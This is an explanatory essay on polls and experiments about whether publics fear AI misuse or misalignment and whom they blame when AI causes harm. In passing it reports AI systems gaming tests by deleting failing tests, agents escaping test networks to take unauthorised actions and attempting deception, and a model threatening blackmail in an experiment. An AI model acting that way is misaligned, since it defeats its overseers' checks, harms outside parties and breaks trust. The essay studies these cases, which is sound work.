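# Why publics blame the people who control AI rather than AI systems, and what that means for safety politics

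## Three kinds of AI risk and what it means to blame someone for them

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the research concerns systems that act against their builders' wishes, such as a program that deceives its testers or works around an attempt to shut it down. Polls so far suggest that the public tends to focus on the people in charge. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that just over half of American adults were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing so on their own. Most people also hold a system's maker responsible when it misbehaves. A voter angry at a company and a researcher afraid of its software may support the same law, but they may also misunderstand each other's concerns for years.

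### Misuse, power concentration and misalignment

Specialists have no settled vocabulary for AI risks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database run from MIT, collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 earlier lists and found the same word used for different dangers. "Privacy" could refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. The repository's 24 categories are a workable starting point for defining the three risks that recur in arguments about blame.

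Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI system as a tool. The Repository divides it into large-scale disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, and fraud or manipulation aimed at individuals. For example, a man misuses AI if he clones a stranger's voice from a video clip, using software that does what he asks, and then phones her father to beg for money.

Power concentration means that AI gives a few companies, governments or individuals much more power than everyone else. The Repository's category, power centralization, is slightly wider because it also covers the unfair sharing of AI's benefits. Suppose nearly every accountant in a country comes to depend on one company's AI to prepare tax returns. That company could raise its prices or drop a customer it dislikes, and the customer would have nowhere else to go. This can happen without a crime or a fault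 in the software.

Misalignment is an AI system acting against the goals or values of the people who design or use it. In a minor case familiar to programmers, a coding assistant told to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests that fail. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the system gets the reward without doing the intended task. The Repository's definition covers a range from this kind of behaviour to systems that deceive people to gain power.

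These categories overlap. Slattery and colleagues' definition of misalignment includes behaviour that humans may introduce during design. They also keep a separate category for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, which could cause mass harm through a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. When they coded the risks by cause, they attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Those figures count descriptions in documents, not how often each kind of harm occurs, and the researchers warn that many risks arise from human decisions and system behaviour together. Still, the specialist literature splits almost evenly between the two causes, while pollsters sometimes ask the public to choose one.

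Experts also rank misuse only slightly above the other two risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The 272 panellists estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organisations carry on as they are. The average estimates were 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for power centralization and about 17% for misalignment, with wide margins around each. The gap is larger in the public documents of the world's 100 largest listed companies. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found that 35 of them acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks as a risk, two acknowledged misalignment and none acknowledged power centralization.

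### Four questions that sound like one

Pollsters and headline writers often treat an answer to one of four questions as an answer to all of them: what people fear, who caused the harm, who is to blame, and whom people distrust.

The first question is about a threat source, the thing a respondent expects harm to come from. The second is about causation, which doesn't require wrongdoing, as when a storm causes a flood. Blame is a judgement that someone did wrong and is answerable for the harm. Theories of blame try to explain how people move from identifying a cause to blaming someone, and many focus on intention and control. Distrust is a standing expectation about a person or an institution, and it can exist before anything has gone wrong.

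An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Engineers at an AI company are testing an agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. They tell it to look for weaknesses in a practice network, but it finds a route to the open internet, breaks into an unrelated firm and copies that firm's customer records. A pollster then phones a woman who has read the news. She is frightened of the AI, because she had no idea that software could do this. She also thinks the AI caused the break-in, because no employee picked the target or knew about it. But she blames the AI company, because it ran the test without sealing off the network, and she distrusts its chief executive, who had promised that nothing like this could happen.

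Her answers are consistent, but a newspaper with only the first could report that the public fears rogue AI, and another with only the third could report that the public blames corporations. Fear of human misuse also doesn't determine which human someone will blame. A man who most fears scammers may put most of the blame on the developer that released a voice-cloning tool with no safeguards.

Real questionnaires blur these lines. Demand Progress, an American campaign group, sponsored a poll of 2,000 adults, the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous". It gave the development of biological or nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples, and 63% said yes. Respondents thinking of terrorists and those thinking of a scheming chatbot would both have said yes, so the figure measures alarm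 without distinguishing between these dangers.

The word "responsible" causes a similar problem. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for *addressing* each risk, and told panellists to consider who ought to lead the effort, who has the skills and resources for it, and who contributes to the harm. That is mostly a question about future duties, in the sense that a fire brigade is responsible for putting out fires it did not start. The panel gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as regulators, and rated ordinary users and bystanders as moderately responsible at most. Someone could accept all of these ratings and still blame a particular user for a crime.

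"Trust" is an even looser term. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust interchangeably. Trust can mean confidence in a system's reliability or in the institution behind it. A person who thinks the software works well but its owner is dishonest might reasonably answer no to "do you trust AI?"

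### Who the controllers are

A controller is any person or body that builds, owns, deploys, governs or uses an AI system and could have acted otherwise. The last condition is there because it makes little sense to blame someone who had no choice.

The developer trains the model and decides what it should refuse to do. The deployer puts the model into a product or workplace, as a bank does when it adds a chatbot to its website. The user types the request. The owner, who may be a founder, a parent company or shareholders, sets budgets and can replace the chief executive. The regulator writes or fails to write the rules.

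The Delphi study used a different list of seven groups, including infrastructure providers, which supply computing power and data, and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions. Affected stakeholders are not controllers, and one panellist wrote that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". Owners had no group of their own, which makes it harder to compare the panel's views with those of members of the public who blame "the billionaires".

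"The controller" is often several parties. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an image-recognition model to diagnose skin cancer and a retailer that uses the same model to process returned stock. The hospital may harm patients if the model is less accurate on darker skin, and the retailer may lose money if fraudsters learn to fool it. Each decides how to use the model, but neither had any say in its training. If the model misses a cancer, a critic could fault the developer for its choice of training images, the hospital for relying on the model, the doctor for accepting its output and the regulator for allowing the product on the market. One firm can also have several roles. Of the 100 largest companies, 96 deployed AI, 53 built specialised systems, 25 supplied infrastructure and 13 built general-purpose models, a total of 187 roles.

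So "the company" in the woman's answer about the break-in could mean the engineer who set up the test, the manager who approved it or the board that wanted the product out by summer. A pollster who offers only "the company" and "the AI" as answers won't learn which one a respondent means.

### How to read a poll about AI

Poll results can depend heavily on how people are recruited. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random, typically from addresses or telephone numbers, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. In an opt-in panel, people sign themselves up. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, put the same question to a randomly recruited panel,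 3% agreed. Random sampling is expensive, and most academic studies of AI attitudes don't use it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports that of the 112 studies whose sampling could be classified, only 18% used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

Pollsters then weight the responses, so if young adults make up a fifth of the country but a tenth of the sample, each of them counts twice. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults from a probability panel, weights by age, sex, race, education and region. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely voters from web panels, also weights by vote in the 2024 presidential election and by whether respondents passed attention checks. Weighting corrects only for differences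 that someone has measured, so it could miss any tendency for people who join web panels to feel more at ease with technology.

The margin of error is the range within which the true answer probably lies, or, as Kennedy and Atske (2026), in *How precise are polls really?*, put it, the pollster's "wiggle room". For a result near 50%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(0.25 × d ÷ n)

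where n is the number of respondents and d is the design effect, a measure of how much precision the weighting has cost. Annenberg's 1,320 respondents would give a margin of 2.7 percentage points with no design effect. With the actual design effect of 1.67, the margin is about 3.5 points, as if the pollsters had interviewed some 790 people. The Demand Progress poll states a margin of 2.19 points, which is exactly what the formula gives for 2,000 people if weighting costs nothing. A small margin can simply reflect a less cautious calculation, and for opt-in samples the formula has no firm footing anyway, because it assumes random selection.

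Other cautions apply to almost every chart of AI opinion. Subgroups are small. Annenberg's sample contained 157 independents, and Pew Research Center puts the margin of error for about 160 respondents at 8 points. The margin on the gap between two answers is also roughly double the margin on either one, so a five-point lead in a poll of a thousand people may be due to chance. The stated margin also doesn't cover every kind of error. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites an analysis of 4,221 late-campaign polls whose real margin was 6 to 7 points, about twice the usual figure. Polls about AI have no equivalent of an election result to check them against.

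The form of the question also affects what a poll measures. A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one option even if they agree with several. It ranks the options but doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone terrified of both misuse and misalignment can give the same answer as someone faintly bothered by one of them. A rating scale asks about each danger separately and captures intensity, though people can rate everything as alarming. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on an American poll in which 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, while 6% placed AI among their top two issues. Both numbers are sound, but the first measures how likely voters think extinction is and the second measures how highly they prioritize AI as an issue.

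Offering a middle option also changes the results. When Pew let Americans say they were equally concerned and excited about AI, 37% did, and 9% said they were more excited than concerned. In a Quinnipiac poll that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% chose good. Roser compared five surveys that phrased the question differently and found more negative than positive answers in all of them, so opinion seems to lean negative, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

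Open-ended questions show what comes to mind without prompting, but a coder must then sort the replies into categories. For example, the coder has to decide whether "Big tech letting it get out of control" belongs under misalignment or distrust of companies. Many people's views also shift at least a little over time. When Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, their answers on AI's likely impact on the United States correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

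Most of the evidence on fear and blame comes from the United States and Britain, and findings from these two countries may not hold elsewhere. In Biały and colleagues' review of research on AI attitudes in general, 28.3% of the studies covered the United States, 9.6% Germany, 9.2% the United Kingdom and 8.4% China. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than Americans or Britons. Gallup found in 2026 that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which it called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Little is known about whether people in Lagos or Jakarta would divide their answers between the AI, the company and its chief executive as Americans do.

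## What people fear more: AI used by humans or AI acting on its own

When asked to choose, more Americans say they are concerned about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked adults which concerned them more, AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". In that poll, 52% chose misuse, 33% chose autonomous agents, and 12% gave no opinion. Another 2% volunteered that humanity would not be harmed. Among those who chose one of the two options, about 61% chose misuse.

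September's 19-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Quinnipiac's previous AI poll, in March, reached 1,397 adults with a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In a similar sample, the margin of error on the gap between the two answers would be about 6 points, roughly a third of the lead. The university polls by telephone, and for the July edition of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), live interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers, a sounder method than an opt-in web panel.

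### Picking one fear without dismissing the other

A headline writer could turn the 33% into "only a third of Americans fear rogue AI". The rest of the poll makes that reading hard to defend, because 73% of the same respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. They can't all be different people from the 52% who picked misuse, since the two groups together come to 125% of the sample. The smallest possible overlap is

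73 + 52 − 100 = 25

At least a quarter of all respondents were more concerned about human misuse but also concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. That is nearly half of those who picked misuse. The real overlap is probably larger. If the two answers were independent, it would be about 38% of all respondents (0.73 × 0.52). The highest it could be is 52%.

The calculation depends on counting the 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. The 38% who were very concerned and the 52% who picked misuse add up to 90%, so those two groups need not overlap. People can also fear for human survival without fearing misalignment. Someone who imagines a terrorist using AI to design a virus could give both answers out of the same fear of other people.

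A CBS News poll from the same month avoids this second difficulty by asking about AI acting alone without making anyone choose. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though this wasn't the most common worry in the poll. If the two samples are comparable, at least one American in six worries about AI acting alone but wouldn't name it as the greater danger.

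People also want protection against losing control of AI. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This makes it very unlikely that two-thirds of the country thinks the danger is science fiction.

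### Ratings of sixteen dangers

Rating scales allow a finer comparison. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order.

Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control. All three usually have a person or a government behind them. Half the participants read longer descriptions, which mentioned a Russian propaganda campaign, callers who clone a child's voice to ask a parent for money, and regimes that use cameras to track people. Job losses ranked fourth, power concentration fifth and autonomous weapons sixth.

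The items closest to misalignment ranked lower. Ceding control to AI, meaning a gradual handover of decisions rather than a machine revolt, came seventh. Superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at everything, came thirteenth, ahead of only low-quality AI content, relationships with chatbots and the possible suffering of AI systems.

The rankings exaggerate these differences, though. Fifteen of the 16 concerns, including superintelligence, averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"). The top three were clearly ahead of everything from fifth place down, but adjacent concerns often had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between power concentration in fifth place and ceding control in seventh means little.

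People who were alarmed by one danger also tended to be alarmed by the others. Every pair of concerns had a positive correlation, averaging 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. These results are evidence against a split between people who fear criminals and people who fear machines. Many people who answer "humans" in a forced choice are probably also quite worried about AI acting alone, perhaps more so than someone who answers "agents" but is less worried about AI in general.

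The study gives little support to the idea that superintelligence ranked low because nobody had explained the danger. Participants who read the long descriptions, including an account of how a machine told to make money might try to stop anyone switching it off, were on average only 0.14 points more concerned than those who read a single sentence, and the difference could easily be chance. But that figure is an average over all 16 concerns, so it could hide a larger effect on one of them. The description of superintelligence also mixes two fears, first of a person who controls the world through a superintelligence and then of a system that nobody can control, so a participant who gave it a 4 may have been thinking of the person.

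The sample was small and came from an online recruitment platform. Three-quarters of participants said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI. The ordering of the dangers deserves less weight than the finding that people who worry about one tend to worry about the others.

### What people say in their own words

Answers to open-ended questions are less tidy than a forced choice or a set of ratings.

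For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, published in September 2025, Pew Research Center asked the 57% of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain their main reason in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The erosion of human skills and connections was mentioned by 27%, misinformation by 18% and people's ability to control AI by 17%. Only 11% named crime and other nefarious uses. Loss of control therefore ranked ahead of misuse, which appears to reverse the later Quinnipiac result.

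But the reversal depends on what "control" means. One man in the control category wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which is a complaint about governments, and he may not have been thinking of an AI agent escaping from its makers. The misinformation category is also unclear, because it could include both propagandists who use AI to lie and chatbots that make things up unprompted. If even a third of those answers were about propagandists, misuse would be as common an answer as control.

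The American online polling company Civiqs sorted replies into narrower groups in *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), for which 4,565 people answered the question "In what ways do you think Artificial Intelligence is unsafe?" AI software grouped people by the concern they expressed most strongly, and staff reviewed the results. Malicious use by bad actors accounted for 14% of the replies, and deepfakes, impersonation and identity fraud for another 8%. AI becoming autonomous, which Civiqs also labelled the "Terminator scenario", accounted for 8%, so misuse was the main concern of almost three times as many people.

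A further 12% wrote about a lack of control and regulation. Most of the replies Civiqs quotes from this group are about people, so it seems fairer to read them as worries about those who control AI than about AI itself. One respondent thought companies were chasing profit too fast to put in safety features, and another wanted to know who was monitoring the programmers. If the whole group did have machines in mind, the lead would shrink to 22% against 20%.

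Some respondents distinguished between people and machines without prompting. "It is humans with bad intentions that are the problem," one wrote, after calling the technology benign. Another said AI wasn't scary, but "Capitalists who want to replace workers with it do scare me". Civiqs filed that reply under jobs, so a count of the misuse categories would exclude it.

In both sets of answers, many people named neither danger. In the Civiqs data, 70% of the replies fall outside misuse, fraud and autonomous AI. The largest group, at 21%, worried about errors and false output, and 11% wrote about dependence and the loss of critical thinking. A pollster who offers only "humans" and "agents" is asking many people to rank two fears they wouldn't have brought up themselves.

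### Specialists put the dangers in a similar order

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the largest survey of AI researchers, suggests it is wrong to expect researchers to worry more about misaligned systems and the public to worry more about criminals. Working from University College London, the team invited 99,516 people who had posted recent AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from 92 countries. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

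Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Alignment and control drew 4.0%, power concentration 3.9%, and existential risk (catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI) 3.4%. One researcher worried about armies, criminals and greedy corporations using much stupider systems, rather than about a superintelligence going rogue like the computer in a film. Even among those who thought artificial general intelligence (AI with human-like ability across most tasks) was inevitable, only about 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

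The table compares these answers with the public's. It counts only replies that clearly fit one danger or the other, and the last column excludes everyone else.

| Survey | Who answered | Deliberate misuse | AI acting on its own | Misuse as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, forced choice | US adults | 52% | 33% | 61% |
| Civiqs, open question | US registered voters | 22% | 8% | 73% |
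| Pew Research Center, open question | US adults who rate AI's risks as high | 11% | 17% | 39% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, open question | AI researchers | 10.6% | 7.4% | 59% |

For the researchers, the fourth column adds alignment and control to existential risk. The sum may count a few people twice, because a reply could receive up to three labels. The table omits a separate category that the survey team called "misuse", at 9.9%, because it covered incorrect or inappropriate use as well as use by "the wrong hands". Including it would raise the researchers' share from 59% to 73%. Either way, the researchers look much like the public in two of the three American surveys, all except the one with the ambiguous "control" category.

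The survey of researchers warrants caution. Fewer than 8% of those invited completed it, and more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. They answered in mid-2024, more than two years before the Quinnipiac poll, which followed a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents. Researchers may have changed their minds since.

More recently, in late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked the experts in the Delphi study to pick, from 24 risks, the three that most concerned them over the next five years. If they had picked at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, power centralization by 23.5%, disinformation by 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality by 21.6% each. No risk came close to a majority. The dangerous capabilities category covers both misuse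 and misalignment, so its 21.6% can't be counted wholly as either.

National security specialists also worry most about misuse, but they take misalignment seriously too. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed practitioners and policymakers. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 72% of them put adversarial misuse, such as biological or cyber weapons, among their top three concerns. Yet 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. IST's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that more than half thought the risk of a catastrophe from such a loss of control was already at or above the level they could accept. Asking respondents to choose only one fear would have hidden most of this concern about losing control.

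Specialists and the public seem to differ only slightly over misuse and misalignment. They differ far more on whether AI is worth having. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers in their sample with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Both groups named the same top three harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from around the world and the public sample was British, though the British researchers didn't differ much from the rest.

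Specialists disagree about how serious a risk power concentration is. The Delphi panel ranked it second out of 24 risks, but it came thirteenth in the researchers' open answers, behind hype and the public's poor understanding of AI. Members of the public put it fifth out of 16 in the Clearer Thinking ratings. The formats differ too much for an exact comparison, but experts have no single view of this danger to compare with the public's.

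### How much the wording could matter

The phrase "autonomous AI agents" is probably the weakest part of the Quinnipiac question. If an extortionist tells an agent to make money, and the agent decides by itself to break into a hospital's records, then both a human using AI and an autonomous agent have done harm, and a respondent could defend either answer. Someone who blames the extortionist might well choose "humans" even if the agent frightens her more.

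Many respondents may also have had only a vague idea of what an agent is. In August 2025, 49% of Americans told Civiqs that they had never used an AI chatbot or hadn't heard of one. "Autonomous" can also suggest a computer turning down a loan application rather than an AI rebelling against humans. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes unease about AI making important decisions without human supervision in areas such as jobs, finances and health.

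The human option, by contrast, is broad and easy to picture. It includes scammers, dictators, hackers and armies. When the university polled Americans about AI in March, amid reports that the Pentagon had used it in military operations in Venezuela and Iran, a slight majority opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, Bloomberg reported. People can fear misuse without believing that machines will become smarter. That could matter a good deal, because in a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025, reported by Android Central, 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

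Two other dangers have no obvious place in the question. One is harm that no person or machine intends. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, though 51.7% also expected valuable ones. The other is concentration of power, which can happen without anyone setting out to harm humanity. When CBS News (2026) asked in May what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging AI's use, 78% said yes to "give themselves more power". Presumably only some of them would count that as humans using AI to do harm. The 52% therefore can't be read as a measure of fear of criminals alone, or of fear of companies.

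The order of the options is easier to deal with. People polled by telephone sometimes favour the option they heard last, so pollsters can reverse the order for half the sample, as AP-NORC (2025) did when it asked whether the country was heading in the right or wrong direction. To turn the Quinnipiac result into a tie, an order effect would have to move between nine and ten in every hundred respondents from one answer to the other. That would be a very large effect, but not impossible among people with no settled opinion.

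The overlap calculation is more sensitive to wording than the ranking is. It uses the 73% who were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, a statement that is easy to agree with. If the 27% in Jain's poll who thought extinction likely are used instead, the sum is less than 100, so the arithmetic no longer guarantees any overlap. The calculation therefore shows that many people who rank misuse first are also uneasy about AI and human survival, but not that they think extinction is likely.

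American averages also don't show what different political groups fear. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties differ on how serious the risks are, but they could still agree on which danger is worse. In the Clearer Thinking study, conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and bias, but political leaning made no appreciable difference to ratings of scams, power concentration or superintelligence.

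British polls are broadly consistent with the American ones, though they did not test the same choice. In December 2025, 75% of British adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, almost the same as the American 73%, although fewer were very concerned (29% against 38%). When YouGov asked what they would never trust AI to do, 72% chose acting on their behalf without approval for each action. The leading fears in the 2023 British survey, such as disinformation and cybercrime, mostly involve human culprits. The 52–33 split is an American result, and people in more optimistic countries, such as China and India, might divide quite differently. The survey of researchers is little help here because only 17% of its respondents worked in low- and middle-income countries, and they were AI specialists who had published in English.

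## Whom people hold responsible when an AI system causes harm

Harm that nobody asked for is a better test of whether people blame controllers than misuse is, because misuse involves an obvious person to blame, such as a scammer who picks a victim. An engineer whose AI breaks into a stranger's computer during a test may be as surprised as the stranger.

In summer 2026, AI systems gained unauthorised access to outside computers during testing. That August, YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for incidents like these, and 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI system. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% said they didn't know.

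Among those who named anyone, about two-thirds named the AI company, and four times as many people picked the company as picked its staff. Between 55% and 58% of every age group chose the company. People over 65 were more likely than others to blame the researchers or engineers (21%, against 10–14%). YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so small gaps like this one deserve little weight, but the company's 42-point lead over its staff is large enough to take seriously.

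This was a forced choice, so plenty of those who chose the company may also think that regulators should have been watching.

A company that tests its own model is its developer, deployer and user, so it is unclear from the 56% which role people object to. In a related case that summer, no single "company that built and deployed" the system existed. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models made by Anthropic and OpenAI when some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the institute's set-up choices partly enabled the behaviour. Someone who blames whoever ran the test would blame AISI, while someone who blames the maker would mostly blame Anthropic, whose model took 17 of the 19 actions.

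### Offering the AI itself as a culprit

YouGov's write-up doesn't list the AI itself among the answers. The listed shares add up to 99%, so even allowing for rounding, fewer than 4% of respondents gave any other answer. Either YouGov didn't offer the AI as an option or almost nobody chose it. The first is more likely, because if YouGov had found that hardly anyone in Britain blames the AI, it would probably have said so.

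If the poll didn't let respondents blame the AI itself, anyone who thought it was most at fault would have had to say "don't know" or choose its maker. In that case, the poll shows only which humans people hold responsible when they have to pick a human, and the 56% can't show that Britons hold the company more responsible than the AI.

An American experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), of New York University and Boston University, did include the AI among the parties participants could hold responsible. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* analysed responses from 815 people recruited online, none of whom had a background in computer science. Each participant read six short stories in which someone used an AI system and harm followed. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about allergens, and the customer had a life-threatening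 reaction. After each story, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3), with no ties.

Before reading anything else, participants gave the user an average rank of 1.79, the developer or deployer 2.00, and the AI 2.22. Random ranking would have given each an average of 2. The AI came last, as one would expect if people blame controllers, but its average was far from the 3.00 it would have had if everyone had ranked it last.

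The average also sets a minimum on how often people ranked the AI above a human party. Each first place pulls the AI's average two points below 3, and each second place pulls it one point below, so

(2 × share of first places) + share of second places = 3 − 2.22 = 0.78

Together, the two shares must therefore make up at least 39% of the rankings, in which participants held the AI more responsible than the user, the developer or both. How often they put it first is less certain, because any figure from zero to 39% fits the average.

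That is a lot of responsibility to assign to software, though the design of the questions may explain some of it. "Responsible" can mean "the cause", and in most of these stories the AI did produce the error. "User" is also ambiguous in the restaurant story, where it could mean the restaurant, which both deployed and uses the chatbot, or the customer, who asks it questions. Participants who took the customer to be the user had good reason to hold the AI more responsible than a person with an allergy.

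A more serious limitation is that although Hou and colleagues offered the AI as a culprit, none of their stories involved a system acting without instruction. YouGov asked about such a system but probably didn't offer that option, so it seems neither study made people choose between blaming a company and blaming its AI for something no one told the AI to do.

Killoran and Park (2026) argue in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that people instinctively blame the technology, because modern systems are opaque and seem to act for themselves. They warn that this can shield the engineers and executives whose decisions shaped the system. Their main example is a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, whose AI tool allegedly denied elderly patients care that their doctors had approved. The families who sued said the company knew that the tool had a 90% error rate and counted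 on fewer than 1% of patients appealing.

The example fits their warning poorly. The families did not accept "the algorithm decided" as an answer. They sued the company, and UnitedHealth argued in its defence that human reviewers had made every coverage decision. Participants in the experiment also ranked the AI, on average, as less responsible than either human party. The experiment supports a weaker version of the argument, that many people give the AI some of the responsibility but fewer give it most of the responsibility.

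Killoran and Park are more persuasive about what people mean when they blame an AI. They don't think an AI can really be responsible, since it can't understand a moral wrong or make amends for one, but they treat complaints about it as clues to which humans failed. "I don't know how it works" suggests that the designers explained too little, and "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that an institution handed over too much authority. On this view, a patient who is furious with an insurer's algorithm may already be close to blaming the insurer, and a ranking that puts the AI first doesn't necessarily mean that people excuse the company.

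### Whether talk of "rogue" AI protects its makers

The summer's incidents also started an argument about vocabulary. In *‘Going rogue’*, a column for the business magazine Fortune, Ahmed (2026) complains that people discuss faulty models as if they were human, saying that they "go rogue", "escape" or "hallucinate" rather than malfunction. Ahmed thinks this helps technology companies, because if the public believes that AI agents act autonomously, human responsibility for building them "dissipates".

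Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, similarly said that Anthropic's models "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That description doesn't fit every case. AISI's staff set their agents a task but never told them to deceive anyone, and some of the agents tried to. Calling an AI a mere tool can also lead people to blame whoever typed the instruction and overlook the developer who trained the model to pursue a task so persistently.

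Hou and colleagues tested something close to Ahmed's claim about responsibility, which is a prediction about readers. After the first six stories, most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (such as those that suggest films). Half of these participants read versions full of human-like language, in which nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half read the same content in plainer terms, in which nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Everyone then ranked the three parties again in six new stories. The researchers compared how much the rankings had changed in the two groups, so any difference between the old and new stories should cancel out.

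They reported the results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. Here, the factor in favour of no effect is

probability of the data if the wording has no effect ÷ probability of the data if the wording has an effect

A value of 1 means the data fit both hypotheses equally well. The researchers used a convention in which a value above 3 is moderate evidence for no effect, a value above 10 is strong evidence, and anything between one-third and 3 is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test is less useful for this purpose because, when it fails to find an effect, the reader can't tell whether the effect is absent or the study was too small to detect it.

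With both technologies combined, the Bayes factors in favour of no effect were 6.67 for the user's responsibility, 6.36 for the developer's and 7.32 for the AI's. A Bayes factor multiplies the odds a reader started with. A reader who began undecided about whether wording changes the AI's share of responsibility should therefore end up about 88% confident that it doesn't (7.32 ÷ 8.32), while one who began four to one in favour of an effect should end up about 65% confident.

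The result depends on how large the researchers assumed any effect would be, which was roughly a quarter of a rank. A much smaller effect would be hard to tell from none. The evidence is also weaker for language models alone, which are closer to the systems Ahmed had in mind. The factor was 4.91 for the developer's responsibility, but only 2.64 for the user's and 2.82 for the AI's, both inconclusive. When the researchers assumed that any effect would be half as large, the developer's factor fell to 2.60. A large, immediate shift of responsibility from companies to AI systems is therefore unlikely, but the experiment can't rule out a small one.

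A fifth group of 97 people read more alarming articles, which warned of catastrophic risks and included one about an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to blackmail an executive. Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37.

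Their views on responsibility changed much less. The evidence favoured no change for users (4.83) and, only just, for developers (3.27). It was inconclusive for the AI itself, whose average rank moved slightly towards more responsibility, from 2.24 to 2.17. These figures are rougher than the others because they come from comparing this group only with its own earlier answers, and the stories had changed in between. Still, this is probably the most direct evidence against Ahmed's prediction. After reading about an AI that schemed against a human, participants thought worse of AI but held developers about as responsible as before.

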